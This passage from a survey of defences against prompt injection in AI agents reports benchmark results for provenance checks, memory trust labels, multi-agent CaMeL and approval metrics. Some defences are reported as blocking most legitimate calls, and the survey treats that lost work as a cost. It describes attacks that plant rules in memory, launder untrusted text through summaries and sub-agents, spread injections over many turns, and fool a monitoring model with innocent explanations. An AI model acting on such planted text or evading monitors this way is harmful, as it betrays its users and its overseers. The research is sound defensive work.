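The provenance check stopped these attacks by blocking nearly all calls. On AgentDyn, it proposed a cut for 5,842 of the 6,647 recorded calls. Permissions provided most of the security that still allowed useful work, and Li and colleagues found no security benefit unique to the full combination.

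The full version also halved utility on AgentDyn in this experiment, which used a different mix of tasks than the full benchmark. The small losses in the main results may therefore not carry over to other workloads.

The researchers also ran an automated search for stronger attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none against PACE, so its true success rate against PACE is below about 11% with 95% confidence. All 30 attack goals lay outside the user's permissions, so the search didn't test whether an attacker could misuse a permission that the user had granted.

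### Is the origin of the arguments enough?

An injection can prompt a harmful call to a trusted recipient, as in the earlier example of the hotel page and the salary records. This raises the question of whether a defence should also check what caused the call.

Legitimate calls often depend on untrusted text. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so the payment depends on a tool result, but the user has still authorised it.

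Some defences test what caused a tool call. According to *APEX*, one called MELON replays what the agent has read but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. If the agent makes the same call again, the user's request can't have caused it. Another, AttriGuard, weakens any instructions in the tool results and allows a call only if the agent still makes it.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether causal evidence of this kind can separate authorised calls from unauthorised ones. They built 24 cases in which the user authorised an action. In each case, they then moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, without changing the action. A score that compares the influence of the user's request with that of outside text moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases, with both models used to compute it. On average, this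 harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did.

In a related test, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The test used a small number of constructed cases, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. AttriGuard did better in a live test with conflicting outside text, where it reduced the rate of one unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. Causal evidence can therefore help detect attacks, but it is a poor substitute for knowing what the user authorised.

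Origin checks also limit the damage from a hijacked decision. They may be enough protection for an agent that sends routine messages to a few colleagues.

Checking each tool call and its arguments is not enough when a call can do serious harm with values that the check accepts. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool using trusted constants, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

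The problem may grow in long sessions because ROPE's set of accepted values only gets larger, whereas a context label tends to become more restrictive as the agent reads. Each new email from a named source can add addresses and links that an injection could misuse, though the attacker can't add any directly.

Current benchmarks give little evidence about this risk. Many of their attacks need a new recipient or web address, which an origin check looks for. Hempel and colleagues note that no existing benchmark includes an attack made entirely of steps that would each be legitimate.

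Other checks can catch some of the missed cases without tracking what caused each call. A confidentiality rule would stop the salary records from reaching a colleague who isn't cleared to see them. Permissions based on the request would block email in a task that doesn't need it. Neither would help in the earlier example if both Ana and Ben may read the budget, because the user did ask for two emails and both addresses are trusted. If the planner had never read the attacker's text, the injection could not have made it swap the recipients.

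## Trust across memory, summaries and sub-agents

Most of the defences described so far keep their labels inside one running session, but text often outlasts the session. Agents save notes for later sessions, replace old messages with a summary when the context window fills up, and hand parts of a job to other agents. Each time, a program copies text into a new context. If it doesn't copy the label as well, the agent reading that text may treat a stranger's words as trusted.

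### Following one sentence

Suppose the agent organising the workshop reads a hotel page to which an attacker has added an instruction for organisers to send their guest list to a certain address. While the page is in the context, a context-window label marks the context as untrusted, so the policy blocks any email.

The agent might save the sentence in a note about the hotel. A week later, the user starts a new session and asks the agent to finish the arrangements. The program loads the note from the agent's memory, alongside the user's preferences. If the memory holds only text, nothing shows that the sentence came from a web page, and the agent may send the guest list. The rules of Costa and colleagues would keep the note untrusted, but only if the memory stores the label and the program reads it back.

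A long session can lose the trust label even if the agent saves nothing to memory. When the history outgrows the context window, the program may have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. The model might write that the guest list goes to the hotel's events desk, and include the address. If the program inserts this summary as an ordinary trusted message, the attacker's sentence looks like the agent's own conclusion.

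A sound program would label the summary with the join of the labels on everything the model read to write it. Summarizing then saves space but doesn't reduce label creep, because one untrusted page makes the whole summary untrusted.

The program could instead make two summaries. In one call, the model would read only trusted messages, such as the user's requests, and produce a trusted summary. In another, it would summarize the rest, and the program would keep that summary in a variable. This is safe for the same reason as regenerating an answer without the untrusted documents. Anything the agent wrote after reading the hotel page, including its plans, would have to go into the untrusted summary.

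The attacker's sentence can also reach a sub-agent in a message. The main agent might ask a booking agent to reserve the rooms and follow the hotel's instructions, and paste those instructions into the request, including the attacker's sentence. A sub-agent normally treats its caller as its user, so it receives the sentence as part of a trusted request.

In each of these cases, nobody endorsed the sentence, but the agent was the last to write it down, so a program that assigns trust based on the most recent writer will mark it as trusted.

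### Planted rules in later sessions

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, measured how often agents act on planted rules that they have stored. The benchmark combines 24 attack templates with 12 work settings to make 288 cases. In 192 of them, the rule is in outside content such as an imported note. In the other 96, it comes in an instruction attributed to a collaborator with few privileges. Each case can have two sessions:

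1. The agent does a harmless task and encounters the planted rule. The researchers check whether the rule has entered its memory.
2. If it has, they remove the original content and start a new session with an ordinary task. The agent keeps its memory, and the task doesn't mention the attacker's choice.

In the paper's example, a note contains an instruction to name the attacker's company instead of the real recipient in future expense summaries. The note is gone by the time the user asks for a routine summary, but the agent still names the attacker's company.

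The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a rule from outside content had entered memory, the agents followed it in 59.4% to 76.4% of later sessions, depending on the agent and model. In an average of 55.7% of these sessions, the agent followed the attacker's rule but also completed the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping, so a user who checked only that the work was finished would have missed the attack.

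These rates cover only the cases in which the agent stored the rule. The first session also made storage more likely, because it included a request to adopt a workflow convention. A smaller test, with rules planted in images on web pages, includes all cases. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 stored the rule in 52.5% of cases and later made the attacker's choice in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the image contained no rule.

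In six of the image cases, the agent chose what the attacker wanted even though the check had found no complete rule in its memory. Either the check missed a rule or the attack influenced the agent in some other way. A defence that labels only the memories it identifies as instructions could also miss such cases.

### Does old text become safe?

The number of steps since an agent read something is easy to count, and it is tempting to treat a large number as a sign of safety. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, compared it with a second measure. Sequence distance is the number of steps between an injection and a sensitive action, in the order they happened. Influence distance is the length of the shortest path between them in a graph that also contains links recorded in the agent's log. Software adds a link between:

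- writing a stored item and reading it later
- a tool result that returns an identifier and a later call that uses it
- a message from the model and the tool calls it issued together
- a tool call and its result

Each event is also linked to the next, so influence distance cannot exceed sequence distance. In one run, the agent sent an email 16 steps after the injection, but a path of five links connected the two.

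The researchers ran 15 user tasks with six attacks on four models. The 360 runs contained 454 pairs of an injection and a sensitive action. The median distance between the two was 23 steps by order and 12 by recorded links, and the recorded path was shorter in 96.9% of the pairs. A tool call and its result are arguably a single event. Without the links between calls and their results, the median distance by recorded links rose to 16.5, but the recorded path was still shorter in 91.0% of the pairs. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, which have much shorter runs, it was shorter in only 33.8% of 231 pairs.

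The gap between the two distances did not predict which attacks would succeed. Hossain and Haldar tested this on the 274 pairs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini because the two Claude models almost never followed the injections. After they controlled for sequence distance, attack type and model, the gap had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.088).

The coefficients imply that each extra step of sequence distance lowered an attack's odds of success by about 10%. But the odds were about three times as high when the agent saved a note and retrieved it later as when the attack led directly to the action. For a delayed attack with a sequence distance of 23 and a gap of 9, the fitted model predicts a success rate of about 70% on the less susceptible of the two GPT models.

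The researchers also replayed these decisions with a gate that blocks a sensitive action if any untrusted source is within *k* steps. With *k* at 2 or 3, measuring distance by recorded links blocked five of 201 attacks that counting steps missed, and it blocked no additional legitimate actions. The difference fell just short of significance, but p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625 is the lowest value five cases can give in the two-sided test they used. The difference could not have gone the other way, because the recorded distance is never longer than the step count. With *k* at 10, the gate blocked 71 more attacks but also 34 more of the 73 legitimate actions.

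Even influence distance can overstate how far away old text is. If the injected page is still in the context, the model processes it again before every action, but the graph has no link for this. A context-window label accounts for this repeated processing, so it doesn't expire.

*MemHarmBench* gave Claude Code zero, two or four unrelated work sessions between the planted rule and the task it targeted. With GPT-5, when the agent had stored the rule, it followed it 70% of the time with no sessions in between and 60% after four. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 62.5% to 50%. Some rules lose their effect over time, but a defence that dropped the untrusted label after a few sessions would let most of these attacks through.

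### Attacks spread over many turns

Long sessions also give an attacker more chances. In one set of tests in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker planted text in several tool results and adapted it as the agent worked. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time when the attacker intervened in three or more turns, and 97.6% of the time with six.

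In the other set, the attacker was the user, so these attacks weren't indirect prompt injection. The user asked for a series of steps that each looked harmless. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time with at most two turns and 100% with five or more, but the first rate was already so high that it had little room to rise. The researchers also didn't hold the task fixed while varying the number of turns, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the trend.

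Their defence, ShadowMem, also relies on compression. A small language model keeps short notes on anything in the session that bears on security. Before each action, the same model reads the notes and approves or rejects the action. On GPT-4o-mini, ShadowMem reduced the success rate of the adaptive injections from 98.2% to zero. Against malicious users, it kept the rate at 10% or below at every attack length.

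The notes can be too short. When the researchers trained the model with a heavier penalty on length, the success rate of malicious users rose from 8.3% to 20.8%. All the rates in that comparison are multiples of one in 24, so the rise may come from only a few cases. Still, it fits a general problem with summaries, because a model may omit an early warning that matters later.

An attacker can also influence what the notes contain. In another test, a strong coding agent could read the notes and the judge's reasons after each rejection. It used them to rewrite its requests and succeeded 25% of the time. In one case, it gave an innocent explanation for each fact the notes would record, and nothing in the session could contradict those explanations.

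An integrity label is much less informative than such notes, but it takes up almost no space and no explanation can change it. A program can attach one to a summary of any length. Wang and colleagues place poisoned memories outside ShadowMem's scope.

### A label for each memory

A single trust label works even worse for a whole memory than for a session, because the memory may grow for months without ever being reset.

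Zou and colleagues therefore argue for a label on each item. In their example, several agents review and release software. An attacker hides an injection in a comment on a proposed code change, and the reviewing agent's summary of the comment goes into memory. Another agent later retrieves the summary as trusted and releases malicious code. With item labels, the summary would stay untrusted while other memories remained usable.

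New items are hard to label. If an agent reads ten memories and writes an eleventh, the sound label is the join of the labels of everything in its context. A label based only on the memories the new one seems to draw on would let the agent do more work, but would again require estimating what influenced the model. AgentKernel acknowledges that item labels can be too lenient.

#### MemLineage

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records where each memory came from. Every entry has a digital signature that shows which user, agent or tool wrote it. A signature alone isn't enough, because an agent's summary of a malicious page carries the agent's own valid signature. So each entry also lists its parents, the earlier entries that may have influenced it, and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1.

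Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. A new entry *c* takes the least trusted level among its strong parents:

level(*c*) = max level(*p*), over all parents *p* with weight above τ

Here τ is a threshold the operator chooses. The paper proves that an entry is untrusted if it descends from an untrusted entry through links that are all above τ. The simplest version gives every parent a weight of 1, which amounts to taking the join of the parents' labels. Another version uses a language model to judge how much each parent mattered.

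One test runs across two sessions. In the first, the agent reads an outside vendor's document and saves a summary. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and tries to send an email. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and the email went out. MemLineage kept the summary linked to the document and blocked the email.

That test used a scripted agent, so it confirms that the mechanism works as designed but provides little evidence about real models. With live models, the unprotected agent made the unwanted call in 5 of 20 trials with one model and 2 of 10 with another. With MemLineage, no unwanted call went through for either model.

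Another comparison covers 13 sensitive actions that the user wanted, each with both trusted and untrusted text in the context. A label on the whole context blocked all 13. Checks on individual arguments blocked every value that came from the attacker and let 9 of the actions go ahead. For some of those 9, the program replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted source, such as the payee on a genuine bill.

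The proof depends on the program recording every parent and the weights staying high. Ouyang and Hou show what happens when a judge gives less weight at each step of a chain of summaries:

weight at step *k* = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth, where the weight is about 0.22. An entry with no strong parent counts as trusted, which helps the attacker. A summary also counts as trusted if the agent saves it without recording the document behind it. By default, the software takes the parents from the most recent retrieval, so it could overlook an untrusted memory that the agent retrieved earlier and still has in its context.

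A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent. This closes one gap, but it also blocks an email that the user had directly asked the agent to remember. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports a more general objection from Louck, a proof that no defence based only on content or derivation history is sound if an attacker can launder text through summaries or trusted tools. Louck's alternative sets an item's authority by its origin when the program first writes it, and raises that authority only after independent corroboration.

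#### PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trusts text only if the user typed it or someone has seen and confirmed it. With this rule, the system doesn't have to estimate influence. Everything else in memory is untrusted, including the agent's own summaries of untrusted text, however many times the agent has rewritten them.

The planner receives only a name that stands for an untrusted memory, as in the dual-LLM pattern. A quarantined model can search the memory and return more such names. If the planner needs to read a value or pass it to a sensitive tool, the program shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or a separate language model then accepts or rejects it.

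The paper proves two theorems and checks them in the proof assistant Lean. The first covers actions. Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second covers the planner's behaviour. Take two runs with the same typed input, the same random choices and the same schedule, but any differences in their untrusted memories. Then

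same display record ⇒ same behaviour by the planner

The display record includes each decision and everything the program showed for confirmation. A hidden memory can therefore affect the planner only through something that appears in this record.

However, a confirmation lasts, because it is tied to a value and a tool but not to a task, purpose or time. If the user has confirmed Ben's address for email, the agent can use it again for a different email without asking. The first theorem would therefore not stop an agent from sending Ana's budget to Ben. But to cause that mistake, an attacker would have to get the instruction past the gate.

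The table compares PerMIT's results on the Trojan Hippo benchmark with those of an ordinary memory that retrieves relevant text. In this benchmark, one tool result plants an instruction that takes effect in a later session. Utility here is the harmonic mean of scores for seven abilities, so it is zero if any score is zero. All figures are percentages.

| Agent model | Attack success, ordinary memory | PerMIT, accepting everything | PerMIT, model checks itself | Utility, ordinary memory | Utility, PerMIT with self-checks |
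|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 67 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 54 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 79 |

With Kimi K2.5, the system's structure provided most of the protection, since attacks rarely worked even when the gate accepted everything. The two setups didn't use identical tests, so the comparison is approximate. Jiang and colleagues also leave open how well the checking models would resist an attacker who searched for text they accept.

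PerMIT can also share confirmations across users. Once enough users have confirmed an item for a tool, others can use it with that tool without checking it themselves. A rejection puts the item on hold until a panel of later users has voted. Under the paper's assumptions about reviewers, a poisoned item has less than a 1% chance of approval per attempt.

The risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so the researchers recommend a mix of models and people. In their live test of up to 90 agents, each community used a single model family. None of the 12 planted items won approval, but 12 attempts is a small sample.

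#### False memories without instructions

Labels show where a memory came from, not whether it is true. Karunanidhi tested this with plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's account. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored text and reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect injections on other tests blocked none of the 360 false statements, because they contained no instructions.

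The tested memory also labels each item by trust and ranks untrusted items lower in retrieval. The default penalty was too small to make a detectable difference. A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most of the untrusted text was harmless. But when the correct facts came from untrusted sources, the same penalty kept all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted, instead of lowering their scores, but has not built such a system.

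### Boundary laundering between CaMeL agents

An agent that receives a message from another agent may know only who sent it, as may a session that reads a note from an earlier one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call attacks "boundary laundering" when untrusted data from one agent becomes a trusted instruction to the next. They demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator received the user's request and called a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all the job applicants' information, and the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

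1. The database agent's planner wrote a program that read the records. It never saw the planted text.
2. The orchestrator received the records as a hidden value. A quarantined model summarised them, and the planted instruction survived in the summary.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner read the planted instruction and wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the data to the attacker.

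The first two agents ran the same programs they would have run without an attack. The third also kept to the program its planner had written. CaMeL guarantees that an agent's plan depends only on its user's request and other trusted information, but the notification agent's "user" was a program that had pasted in untrusted text.

Labels on values alone would not have helped the third agent. Its planner copied the summary and the attacker's address into its program as ordinary text, so the agent had no record that either had come from the database.

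The paper proves that this problem affects nearly every system of this kind. Suppose an agent has a tool that returns untrusted results, and the system has at least one other agent. If the agent can call a sub-agent, some request will make it pass the tool's result down as part of an instruction. If the agent is a sub-agent, it can return the result to its parent, and the parent can include it in the next instruction. The proof assumes only that users can make requests in which one call uses the result of another.

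#### A separate channel for data

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, and the other contains named values:

```
notify(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables={"summary": applicant_summary}
)
```

The receiving planner sees the instruction but not the values. Its program can fetch a value by name at run time and pass it to a tool. The interpreter ensures that the instruction doesn't depend on any tool result and that each value keeps its labels when it moves to another agent. Keeping the labels allows a policy on recipients or readers to work across the whole system.

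To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models, without any policies on values. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
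| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but 0.2% of the attacks, or about nine of 4,745 cases, and every one that succeeded involved boundary laundering. The weakness may still be serious, because the attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the agents passed messages could target that step.

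Adding the separate channel to CaMeL lowered task completion only slightly. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. Some failures happened because a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different period or machine. The parent's program, which was written in advance, continued without detecting the error.

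Untrusted data can still determine which of two instructions is used, even though the parent's planner wrote both beforehand. The current interpreter can also miss this kind of influence, so a variable may keep its trusted label even though its value depended on an untrusted condition. The guarantee covers only systems in which each sub-agent has one parent and agents communicate through calls and replies. If agents share memory or message each other directly, every item they exchange would need the same separation between instructions and data.

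## What the defences cost in completed tasks

Most of the utility figures so far come from AgentDojo, whose tasks suit defences that fix the plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.49 steps per AgentDojo task, with about 20 tools available. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, the agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it reads anything. A defence can then block every other call with almost no downside for the user.

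AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outsiders. Real websites and emails contain many, such as a checkout page that asks customers to log in first. When a benchmark leaves them out, a defence can make the agent ignore every instruction in outside content without reducing the number of tasks it completes.

Li and colleagues count 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing dynamic planning, while the percentages Costa and colleagues give for Fides imply that about 20 are data-dependent. The definitions differ. A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of calls works in every possible starting state. Li and colleagues use a less formal definition, in which a task needs dynamic planning if some of the necessary actions become apparent only after the agent has seen its environment.

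The earlier request to create a calendar event if any email proposes a meeting is data-dependent, but it arguably needs no replanning, because a planner can foresee both outcomes and write a branch for each. "Do what John's email asks" meets both definitions. Most tasks that only the larger count includes are probably like the calendar request.

If a share *q* of tasks need replanning and a fixed-plan agent completes none of them, its utility is at most 1 − *q*. In AgentDojo, 6 of the 97 tasks need replanning, so the limit is 94%, and the inability to replan can lower an agent's score by only about 6 percentage points.

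With CaMeL, agents still complete fewer AgentDojo tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the CaMeL and Fides papers, say deterministic defences reduce completed tasks by up to 30%. Nikolaou and colleagues' comparison of CaMeL with CaMeLoT gives a rough idea of the completion rate. Their counts imply that CaMeL allowed between 42 and 58 correct programs on the 97 tasks, or 43% to 60%.

### Open-ended tasks

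AgentDyn, released in February 2026, has 60 tasks in online shopping, GitHub and daily life. They take 7.1 steps on average, involve about three applications each and offer the agent 33 tools. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan to what it finds and to follow at least one helpful outside instruction.

The benchmark pairs the tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. Li and colleagues put injections only where an outsider could plausibly write. On a personal website, for example, they put the injection in an advertising banner, whereas AgentDojo puts it in the main text.

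The agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so the researchers instructed them to finish every task without asking. The results therefore show how the agents perform when working unattended. The table gives the percentages for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
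| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Harder tasks alone don't explain these losses. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed about half of the tasks under attack on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

CaMeL writes its program before it reads anything, but on these tasks the request alone isn't enough to work out all the necessary calls. It also completed nothing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B. A planner could prepare enough branches for some of the tasks, but none of these models did. An agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to hijack, so CaMeL's perfect security score is uninformative here.

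Progent lost tasks because the model that writes its permissions struggled to judge which of the many tools the agent would need. Its mistakes accumulated over a long run until the permissions blocked almost every useful tool. The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 4 tasks, compared with 32 for the undefended agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 15, compared with 31.

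DRIFT can approve departures from its initial plan, so it let the agent complete more tasks, but it often rejected departures it should have approved. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a code repository. Ma and colleagues report in their paper on ROPE that DRIFT blocked the agent from copying the repository because the original plan didn't include that step.

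Defences that look for malicious text also lowered utility. PIGuard reduced GPT-4o's utility to 10% because it didn't distinguish helpful instructions from harmful ones. With PromptGuard 2, utility was 60% without attacks and 20.8% under attack, because the detector discarded the whole tool result when it found an injection. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55% of the tasks, but 9% of the attacks succeeded.

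AgentDyn is as unrepresentative as AgentDojo, but in the opposite direction. Every AgentDyn task needs replanning, so an agent that strictly follows a fixed plan can't complete any of them. Xiang and colleagues argue that benchmarks need longer, evolving tasks to show a defence's true utility, and AgentDyn supplies some. But a company choosing a defence would also need to know how often its own users' requests need replanning.

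The benchmark is also small, so each task counts for 1.7 percentage points, and a utility of about 50% has a standard error of roughly 6 points. A difference of two or three tasks could easily be noise, but the differences between CaMeL, DRIFT and no defence are far too large for that.

### ROPE on the same tasks

ROPE restricts where sensitive arguments may come from but does not fix the order of calls, so it should lose less utility on AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues tested it with four agent models. The figures are percentages, and utility is for runs without attacks.

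| Agent model | Utility, no defence | Utility, DRIFT | Utility, ROPE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DRIFT | Attack success, ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 | 18.3 | 36.7 | 49.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 37.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 50.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0 | 31.7 | 45.0 | 61.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 |

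ROPE completed 59% to 84% as many tasks as the undefended agent. Its lead over DRIFT ranged from 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini to 3 points, or two tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. ROPE's loss could be larger under attack. With GPT-4o, it completed 37.0% of the user's tasks in the attack cases, while the undefended agent completed 55.5%.

Ma and colleagues corrected three faulty checks, two of them in AgentDyn, and applied the corrections to every defence. One check could count a repository as deleted by the attacker when the user had asked the agent to transfer it to someone else. Because of the corrections, attack success for the undefended GPT-4o is slightly lower here than in AgentDyn's own results.

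AgentDyn and ROPE share three authors, Ning Zhang, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Chaowei Xiao, so the ROPE team knew well what kind of task the AgentDyn benchmark contained. An independent test would be stronger evidence. But Zhang and Xiao also worked on DRIFT, so the comparison isn't simply between their own system and other people's.

ROPE's utility results also call for caution because they depend on the router, the model that sets its rules for each task. The main results used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agents it protected. With three cheaper routers, the GPT-4o-mini agent's utility fell from 36.7% to between 20.0% and 23.3%. Forbidding those routers from loosening any default rule lowered it further, to between 15.0% and 18.3%, which is no better than DRIFT.

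Ma and colleagues also replaced the router with fixed policies, again with GPT-4o-mini:

| Policy | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Every sensitive value must come from the request | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Default rules, the same for every task | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPE's rules, adapted to each request | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Any value found in the environment is acceptable | 35.0 | 30.6 |

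The undefended agent completed 46.7% of the tasks, so adapting the rules to the request recovered about two-thirds of the completions lost under the strictest policy, with almost no increase in successful attacks. The benefit came from knowing which sources the user had named, and the router can identify those from trusted text alone.

#### How much the request leaves open

Ma and colleagues sorted the 60 tasks by how much the user had specified. In 22, the request gives the action and all its details. In 30, it names the action but leaves at least one detail for the agent to find, such as an email address. The other 8 don't name the action, as in "do what John's email asks".

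ROPE helped most when the agent had to find a detail. Averaged over the four models, the agent completed 44.2% of these tasks with ROPE, 24.2% with DRIFT and 56.7% with no defence. With ROPE, only 0.6% of attacks on these tasks succeeded. Letting the user name a source in advance is most useful for these tasks, because the correct detail is often in a message from that source.

Requests that leave the action open were hard for every defence. But the undefended agents also completed only 37.5% of them, and all four models failed the same three of the eight tasks. With so few tasks, the results are weak evidence of which defence handles these requests best.

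### Adaptive and long-horizon attacks

A defence that lets an agent complete more tasks may also give an attacker more to exploit, so a fixed attack text is a weak test of it. Xiang and colleagues note that nearly all benchmark attacks are static and use simple templates.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated the search for better ones. The attacker plants an injection, and a language model improves it over several rounds:

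1. The model studies a ranked list of earlier injections and suggests why some worked better than others.
2. It writes a new injection, either by revising a good one or by trying a different style.
3. The program tests the new injection against the defended agent on several user requests.
4. It adds the injection to the list, ranked by how many times it succeeded.

The attacker sees only whether each attack worked and doesn't know which defence is running. A single injection has to work for different users, since someone who posts a hotel review can't know what its readers will ask their agents to do. Even with these limits, the attacks got past some defences that had looked perfect. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success against PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0%.

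On AgentDyn, adapting the attacks raised their success rate far more against DRIFT than against ROPE. The rate against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B and roughly doubled with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues found a negligible effect on ROPE. On the AgentDojo tasks, where they give exact figures, the rate against ROPE rose by at most 0.4 percentage points and reached 5.0% with Qwen.

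The difference is consistent with how the two defences work. DRIFT has a language model judge some calls while the agent works, and rewording an injection may change that judgement. ROPE checks where a value came from, which rewording can't change.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that develop over many steps. The benchmark has 644 cases and five types of attack. In two of them the attacker is the agent's own user, so they aren't indirect injections. Another type, called task injection, links the user's task to the attacker's goal through plausible intermediate steps. If the user wants a calendar event and the attacker wants an email sent, the planted text may first give the agent a reason to search the mailbox.

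Spreading out the attack made it much more successful against some models. Against GPT-5.1, a single injected message succeeded in 2.1% of cases and the gradual version in 21.5%. Against GPT-4o, the rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9%. Neither version succeeded against Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Ma and colleagues ran ROPE on AgentLAB's task-injection cases, which use the AgentDojo environments. No attack succeeded with any of the three agent models, and the agents completed 41% to 47% of the user's tasks under attack. With Qwen3-235B, 25.4% of the attacks succeeded against DRIFT and 15.1% against Progent.

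An attacker who takes ten steps instead of one still has to supply an account number or address, and ROPE rejects it if it appears only in untrusted text. But these results cover only one of AgentLAB's five attack types. They also leave largely untested a weakness that origin checks share. An attacker can redirect an action from one value the user already trusts to another.

### Counting approvals

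Comparing a defended agent with an undefended one that never needs approval can exaggerate how much the defence reduces task completion. In practice, many agents stop and ask a person. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads data by itself but asks the user to approve other tool calls. Benchmarks usually let the undefended agent make those calls without asking, but count a blocked call against the defended agent.

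Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose measuring autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without human approval while remaining secure. A system with labels can increase this share because it needs approval only for calls that its policy would block. The researchers use two measures:

- TCR@*k*, the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task. TCR@0 covers fully unattended work, and TCR@∞ allows unlimited approvals.
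- HITL load ("human in the loop"), the total number of approvals in the tasks that the agent completes.

If *v*ᵢ is the number of calls in task *i* that need approval, then for *n* tasks

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*

HITL load = sum of *v*ᵢ over the completed tasks

The table gives fuller results from the AgentDojo tests described earlier, which used GPT-5, included no attacks and assumed that users would approve every request. The basic agent has no labels and needs approval for every consequential action.

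| Agent | TCR@0 (%) | TCR@1 (%) | TCR@∞ (%) | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Context label | 43.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1 | 72.7 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

By this measure, even a single label on the context window helps. The agent completes the same tasks but asks for about a fifth fewer approvals. Prudentia, the version of Fides that plans around its policies, needs about one approval for every eleven completed tasks, while the basic agent needs about three for every four.

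HITL load can be misleading on its own, because an agent that fails more often has fewer completed tasks to count. With GPT-4o, Fides had a load of 7.8, compared with 23.8 for Prudentia, but Fides also completed fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (56.3% against 61.4%).

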